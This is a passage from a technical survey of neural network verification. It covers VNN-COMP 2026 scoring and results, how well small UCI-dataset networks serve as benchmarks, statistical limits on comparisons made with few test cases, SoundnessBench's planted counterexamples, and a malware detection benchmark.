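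On the two smallest datasets, evaluating every set was faster than VeriSHAP, taking 4 and 9 seconds compared with 18 and 20. On the datasets above, it ran out of GPU memory, which is due as much to the program as to the approach. Auto would require running the network about 3.4 billion times, which a program that worked in batches might well manage for a small network. BreastCancer would require over 100 billion runs and Sonar about 10²⁰, so the case for VeriSHAP is much stronger on those two datasets.

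People usually estimate Shapley values from a random selection of sets. A single estimate is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. Boetius and colleagues ran one popular estimator, KernelSHAP, 100 times to see how much its results varied. At the largest sample size that fitted in memory, the 100 runs took 351 seconds on Auto, slightly longer than the exact calculation. They also used exact values to measure the estimators' errors, and found that a newer estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP.

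The "exact" value is exact only for the 100 comparison records. Another 100 patients would give a somewhat different value, and no verifier can remove that variation. The standard error of an average of 100 outputs is a tenth of their standard deviation, so bounds within 1% may be much tighter than a sample of 100 patients justifies.

### How often an output occurs

Weighted bounds can also limit the probability of an output when a network's inputs are random. Suppose the inputs in the two-input worked example are independent and uniformly random between 0.4 and 0.6. Weighted bounds can then limit the probability that the margin m is below 0.3.

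Halving each input's range gives four equally likely boxes. Interval arithmetic proves that m is at least 0.3 throughout two of them but is inconclusive for the other two, so the probability lies between 0 and 50%. Cutting each of the remaining boxes into four produces eight smaller boxes. Interval arithmetic proves the same for two of these, which lowers the upper limit to 37.5%. Further cuts would bring both limits towards the true probability.

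An exact method can calculate this probability directly. The margin is below 0.3 only where x₂ < (0.8 + x₁)/3, a triangle that covers one sixth of the box, so the probability is about 16.7%.

A Monte Carlo estimate, which runs the network on random inputs and counts the results, gets close much sooner. With 1,000 inputs, its standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points. But it can miss rare events. If an unsafe output has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly not produce it, and the estimate will be zero, while a sound upper bound would still be above zero.

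Estimates and bounds can therefore be used to check each other. An estimate slightly outside the bounds could be due to chance, but one many standard errors outside suggests that one of the calculations is wrong or that the two used different input distributions. The choice of distribution matters a great deal for Iris, because independent uniform inputs make a long, very narrow petal as likely as any other shape. A guaranteed probability for those inputs could be far from the share of real flowers that receive the same prediction.

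## Competitions and comparisons across many networks

The people who build a verifier usually choose the networks they test it on. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) limits this freedom by running many tools on a shared set of problems each year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. None of these networks appears to have been trained on the Iris, Parkinson's or Wisconsin data, but some are as small as the networks that were.

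### How the competition scores a verifier

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for returning "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

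A benchmark is a group of related problems. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, the others score in proportion, and a negative total counts as zero. Every benchmark has the same weight, so one with 12 problems about control systems counts as much as one with 1,080 problems about classifying sentences.

Speed matters only because of the time limits. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its limits, which normally total at most six hours. A sentence problem gets 20 seconds, an ACAS Xu problem 116 seconds, and a problem on the largest image network about 20 minutes. Teams choose between cloud computers of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on one with a 24 GB graphics processor (GPU), and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

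αβ-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). It had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools under the same points system. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

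The tools' developers have some influence over the competition's benchmarks. Participants vote on which ones go into the main track, and the αβ-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators.

### How UCI networks compare in size

A layer with n inputs and m neurons has (n + 1) × m parameters, because each neuron has n weights and a bias. An Iris network with eight hidden neurons and three outputs therefore has 5 × 8 + 9 × 3 = 67 parameters. The breast cancer network from the analog-circuit study, with hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, has 409 if it has a single output. The largest network in the 2025 and 2026 competitions is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about two million times as many as the Iris network. (The largest in the main track in 2025 had 68 million.)

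The next table shows ten of the 2026 benchmarks, in rough order of network size.

| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the best tool | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a drone | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Cersyve | safety of control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| SafeNLP | classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 2 |
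| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| MalBeWare | detecting malware | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | synthetic functions | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 32 | 5 |
| cGAN | generating images | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 20 | 0 |
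| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 1 |

The TLL networks have only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, although many of their weights are zero. A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. αβ-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, some of which let only one pixel change, but left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems unsolved.

The SafeNLP networks closely resemble a UCI network, the Wisconsin Diagnostic classifier that Coarsen analysed. The SafeNLP networks have 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. The Wisconsin classifier also has 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, but in four layers of 32. If it has two outputs, it also has 4,226 parameters.

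### Small networks that are still hard to verify

LSNC-ReLU, with 275 parameters, was too difficult for most of the tools. Of its 80 properties, 68 are true, and only αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these; they proved all 68. NNV and PyRAT, which finished fifth and third overall, found counterexamples to nine and eight of the 12 false properties but proved none of the true ones.

These problems involve a neural network that controls a drone and a function V that assigns each state of the drone a number, a little like its energy. If V falls at every step, the drone settles into a stable position. The verifier has to prove that V falls from every state in a ring-shaped region where V lies between two limits. In contrast, a typical UCI query covers a small box around one data point, and most neurons stay either active or inactive throughout that box.

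Simple bounds are also too loose for comparing V before and after a step. Suppose the state is one number x between 0.5 and 1, V(x) = x, and each step multiplies x by 0.9. V then falls by at least 0.05. But interval arithmetic bounds the old value between 0.5 and 1 and the new one between 0.45 and 0.9, so it cannot rule out a rise of 0.4. The verifier has to cut the range into at least seven pieces before the lowest old value in each piece exceeds the highest new one. Seven pieces for each of six inputs would make 7⁶, or about 118,000, boxes. A method that tracks linear relations would prove the decrease in this example without splitting the range, but ReLU layers make the relation between the two values harder to track.

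Cersyve is hard for a similar reason. Its properties have to hold over the whole range of possible states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, while NNV proved only one of the six true properties.

SafeNLP uses ordinary boxes, each built from many rephrased or misspelled versions of one sentence. Each version is converted into 30 numbers, and the box is the smallest one that contains all the versions. Something similar is possible for the Parkinson's data, which has about six recordings per person. The smallest box around one person's recordings would show how much that person's voice varies, which is easier to interpret than a single ε for all 22 features. It would still include some impossible combinations of features.

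A small network can therefore be a demanding benchmark if the property covers a large enough region, but most of the UCI experiments verify properties over much smaller regions.

### When every tool gets full marks

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking once most tools solve all of it. To detect this, Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It first looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It never splits a problem into cases. Kaulen argues that if such a tool solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress.

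SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 46%. On SafeNLP it solved 76%, including all 662 problems with a counterexample, so the winners could beat it only on problems that required a proof. Nobody has reported running it on a UCI network, but it would probably do very well on many of them. On the shallow Iris network in Li and colleagues' experiment, even crude older methods nearly always found the right number of vulnerable flowers.

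A tool can get a perfect score on LinearizeNN without proving any property. The benchmark's networks have four inputs, like an Iris classifier, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. One of them, SobolBox, runs the network on a well-spread sample of inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and declares a property proved if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it found. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". With only four inputs, sampling was enough to get all 59 true properties right. On cGAN, which has five inputs and mostly larger networks, SobolBox gave two wrong answers and scored zero.

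### Start-up time

On an easy problem, a tool can spend more time starting up than solving the query. Ladner and colleagues measured start-up times on trivial networks ranging from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. They allow for start-up time when they apply the time limits. The times they list for individual problems also seem to exclude it, since some are shorter than the tool's start-up time.

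The next table gives the times for the first ACAS Xu problem. It includes the five tools that solved it fastest after starting up.

| Tool | Start-up (seconds) | Solving (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| Vibecheck | 1.7 | 3.62 | 5.32 |
| αβ-CROWN | 5.6 | 2.37 | 7.97 |
| PyRAT | 7.5 | 2.06 | 9.56 |
| ACT | 10.9 | 1.36 | 12.26 |

ACT is second if the clock starts after loading and last if it includes loading. Vibecheck moves from last to second.

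The effect would be far larger on an Iris network. The MILP solver in the Ising-machine experiment took at most about a millisecond. If αβ-CROWN were as fast, its start-up would take 5,600 times as long as the query. A study that restarted each tool for every flower would effectively rank the tools by start-up time, which would put the competition's winner ninth out of 13. Researchers can avoid this by loading each tool once and sending it all the queries, or by reporting start-up time separately.

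### Parts of a verifier that small networks do not exercise

Memory is rarely a concern on a UCI network. Suppose a verifier stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each neuron, in terms of the inputs. For VGGNet16, with 150,528 inputs, one neuron's two bounds take about 1.2 MB in 32-bit numbers, so the bounds for 20,000 neurons would fill a 24 GB GPU. For Iris, the same two bounds take 40 bytes, so Iris results can't be used to compare how well tools save memory.

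GPU tools such as αβ-CROWN also save time by bounding many subproblems at once. An Iris query with three unstable neurons produces at most eight final cases, far too few to use a GPU fully. A CPU tool may therefore be faster than a GPU tool on such a query, even if it is much slower on one with a million cases.

The same limitation affects research on how to search through the cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, noticed that a verifier's lower bound usually improves as it splits more neurons. Their method therefore splits several neurons at once and skips many of the intermediate steps. On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reduced the average time by 17% to 30%. The search trees for the five networks tested had between 163 and 2,535 nodes, presumably on average. With three unstable neurons, the tree has at most 15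 nodes, so there are almost no intermediate steps to skip.

Networks for tabular data normally have no convolutional or attention layers, so they cannot test whether a verifier supports those layers or handles them well. Shallow networks also don't show how bounds loosen with depth. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs but six hidden layers, and SuperSimple proved just 54 of the benchmark's 139 true properties.

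Some of these gaps are possible to close without changing the data. The Relusplitter benchmark takes an existing network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. In the worked example from earlier, the input z to the second neuron lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so the neuron was always on and its output was z. Inside that box, the expression

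0.5 + ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. This illustrates the idea and may not be the exact rewriting that Relusplitter uses. Unstable neurons predicted solving time better than network size did in earlier experiments, so a rewritten Iris network could be a much better test of splitting than the original. It would have the same accuracy and the same robust flowers.

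### Rankings from a single dataset

A tool's rank on one benchmark can be very different from its overall rank. In 2026, five of the six lowest-ranked tools came first or second on at least one benchmark.

| Tool | Good result on one benchmark | Place overall |
|---|---|---|
| n2v | joint first on Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 8th |
| SuperSimple | joint second on MalBeWare | 9th |
| ACT | first on ViT (image transformers) | 10th |
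| nnenum | joint first on LinearizeNN | 11th |
| SobolBox | joint first on TLL Verify Bench | 12th |

This is partly because some tools entered only about half of the benchmarks and scored nothing on the rest. But the table shows how easily a developer could pick a dataset on which a tool looks excellent.

Even the overall order can depend on one small network. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 SafeNLP problems but received 86 penalties, which brought its score on that benchmark down to zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 problems, it would have scored 89.2 and finished third overall instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT. (A penalty does not always mean a false proof. A missing or invalid counterexample also counts, and Ladner and colleagues do not list them separately.)

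König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, criticises rankings by total score for another reason. Two tools may solve the same number of problems but different ones, so a user would do better with both than with either alone. To measure this, König ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. In the main analysis, König checked local robustness for 100 images per network at a radius of 0.012. The study used about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

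No tool was best in every case, and the best ones complemented one another. Of the 2,500 problems on MNIST networks with ReLUs and no pooling layers, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU-based tools, but only 42 were solved by all five. With the three GPU-based tools, 2,308 were solved by at least one and 948 by all three.

König therefore also reports each tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of problems that would go unsolved without it. Suppose tool A solves problems 1 to 80, tool B solves 1 to 79, and tool C solves 41 to 100. C solves the fewest problems, 60, but its marginal contribution is 20 because no other tool solves problems 81 to 100. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0.

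This measure penalises A and B because each makes the other redundant. König also uses Shapley values, treating each tool as the earlier method treated each input feature. Shapley values here divide the credit for each problem equally among the tools that solve it. A, B and C get 33.5, 33 and 33.5, so their scores are almost equal even though their totals are 80, 79 and 60.

These results may not apply to current tools. König tested tools from about 2022 or earlier and used their default settings, whereas competition teams adjust their tools to each benchmark. In the 2026 competition, αβ-CROWN had or shared the best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. The conclusion that no single tool is best is therefore weaker than it was, at least when experts choose the settings.

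The study also has no tabular data. But if different tools solve such different sets of problems within one family of image networks, a ranking on Iris is unlikely to hold for images and may not be predictable from image results.

### How much 30 flowers can show

A test set of one fifth of Iris has only 30 flowers, so if one tool solves one more flower than another, its share of solved cases is 3.3 percentage points higher.

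A perfect result on 30 flowers is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a tool fails on a share p of all similar queries, the chance that it solves 30 randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The limit for other sample sizes is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Successes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
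|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 (all of Iris) | 2.0% |
| 1,080 (SafeNLP) | 0.3% |

To bring the limit below 1%, a researcher would need 299 successes in a row, about twice as many flowers as the dataset contains.

Comparing two tools on the same 30 flowers is a little easier, because only the flowers on which they differ matter. Suppose one tool solves every flower the other solves, plus a few more. If the tools were equally good, each flower on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability that all of these flowers favor the same tool, whichever it is, would be 6.25% for five flowers and 3.1% for six. The better tool therefore has to solve at least six more flowers, or 20 percentage points more, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

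These calculations assume that the queries are independent, but queries on the same network usually are not. If a network has many unstable neurons, all its queries may be hard for a tool to solve. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent results as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of queries per network and ρ is the correlation between them. For 30 flowers and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 4.4. Testing 100 more flowers on the same network would raise it to 4.9, while testing 30 flowers on each of ten networks would raise it to 44.

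This is a reason to train many small networks, since each takes only seconds. Wang and colleagues' 763 Iris networks would support a much more reliable comparison of verifiers than one Iris network with all 150 flowers, even though they all come from the same table. The result would still apply only to Iris networks of that kind.

None of this matters if the question is only whether a tool ever gives a wrong answer, because a single false proof shows that it does.

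### Checking proofs when nobody knows the answer

Competitions are not very good at catching false proofs, because if one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers cannot tell whether the claim is right. In 2023, Marabou's developers reported proofs for every problem in ViT, a benchmark of image transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

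Something similar may have happened in 2026. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 ViT problems, while αβ-CROWN claimed 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT might have a better method for transformers. But the ViT benchmark's developers removed nearly all the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT did not enter the competition's soundness benchmark, and it received ten penalties elsewhere. If its ViT proofs are wrong, αβ-CROWN's score on the ViT benchmark should have been 100 instead of 61.5.

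Zhou and colleagues' solution is to build networks with counterexamples that they know about and other people cannot easily find. They start with synthetic data points and choose a random counterexample near half of them. They then train the network with two goals:

1. At each planted counterexample, a chosen wrong class should beat the right one by a small margin. A larger margin earns no extra reward, because it would make the counterexample easier to find.
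2. Everywhere else near the data points, the network should resist attacks. In each round of training, they search for inputs that fool the network and train it to classify them correctly. They also keep the inputs from the most recent rounds, since the network otherwise tends to forget them.

The benchmark includes only planted counterexamples that still worked after training and that a stronger attack could not find. It has 206 of these hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. Any tool that claims to prove a property that has one of these counterexamples must be wrong. The test revealed bugs in the well-established tools αβ-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

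The 2026 competition used a newer version with two networks and 60 problems. Vibecheck solved 53 without a penalty. αβ-CROWN solved 59 but missed first place because of a penalty on the remaining one. NeuralSAT solved 27 and received eight penalties. The counterexamples were no longer well hidden from the best tools, since αβ-CROWN found 45 of them. If a tool finds a counterexample in its initial search, it never tries to prove the property, so the problem doesn't test whether the tool's proofs are sound.

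The competition also now requires a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. Earlier rules allowed it to lie slightly outside, so one tool could receive credit for a counterexample to a property that another tool had correctly proved. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample cannot invalidate another tool's proof.

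### Computing every answer on a small network

On a small network, a researcher can calculate the right answer without planting a counterexample. An Iris network with one layer of eight hidden neurons has at most 163 linear regions. For each region and each of the two other classes, a linear program can find the smallest ε such that no feature changes by more than ε, the neurons keep the states that define the region, and the other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. The smallest of these results, of which there are at most 326, is the exact distance to the nearest counterexample.

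At a millisecond per linear program, processing all 150 flowers would take about 49 seconds. The researcher could then query each verifier at radii just below and just above the exact distance. Any proof at the larger radius or counterexample at the smaller one would be wrong. Failing to prove the property at the smaller radius would show only that the verifier is incomplete or too slow. These queries are much more likely to expose a mistake than queries at ε = 0.05, where most flowers may be far from the boundary.

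The two radii must differ from the exact distance by more than the rounding error so that the test can separate logical mistakes from floating-point effects. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) found that leading verifiers do not fully account for these effects.

The SAT ReLU benchmark instead uses problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without one, and encoded each as a network with 2 to 100 inputs. Four tools got all 100 right in 2026. CORA received one penalty and SuperSimple received 14, which reduced SuperSimple's score to zero. SuperSimple received no penalties on any other benchmark in the main track, so the problems with known answers revealed errors that thousands of others had not. Ladner and colleagues do not explain what caused them.

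Unlike both benchmarks, an exhaustive Iris test gives the exact distance for every flower, not just a yes or no, so it can also measure how far an incomplete method's bounds are from the true distances. But it only tests the code that an Iris query uses. A verifier could pass for every flower and still have a bug in its code for attention layers, which SoundnessBench would be more likely to find.

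### A benchmark for malware detection

Researchers who use the Wisconsin or Parkinson's data often want a practical task, and malware detection is a possible alternative. A classifier uses features of a program file to predict whether the file is malicious. There is more reason to verify robustness here than for Iris, because malware writers try to change the prediction.

Attackers also cannot change a malware file however they like, since it still has to run. *NNV3* (2026), which presents the latest version of the NNV verifier, describes a malware benchmark based on changes that preserve what the program does, such as adding harmless bytes or editing sections that the computer never executes. A box for such a change contains at least the feature values that an attacker could produce with it, so a proof means that this kind of attack will fail. A box of radius 0.05 around a patient's 30 cell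 measurements has no comparable interpretation.

MalBeWare, the malware benchmark in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, may or may not be the same one. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of it when they published, so it is unclear which changes its problems allow. It has 150 problems on three networks, each with about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. These networks are far larger than any UCI network described here, and some have convolutional layers.

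Several tools still solved nearly every problem. αβ-CROWN solved all 150, and SuperSimple, NeuralSAT and Bright each solved 149. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, solved 148, one fewer than the basic tool. By Kaulen's criterion, MalBeWare is largely solved, although it did distinguish the weaker tools, since CORA solved 126 problems and n2v only 60.

MalBeWare is therefore better than Iris for testing whether a verifier can handle thousands of inputs, but no better for finding the best verifier. A harder version could let the attacker change more of the file, for example by adding more bytes, until SuperSimple no longer solved nearly everything. These larger changes would still be attacks that someone could carry out.
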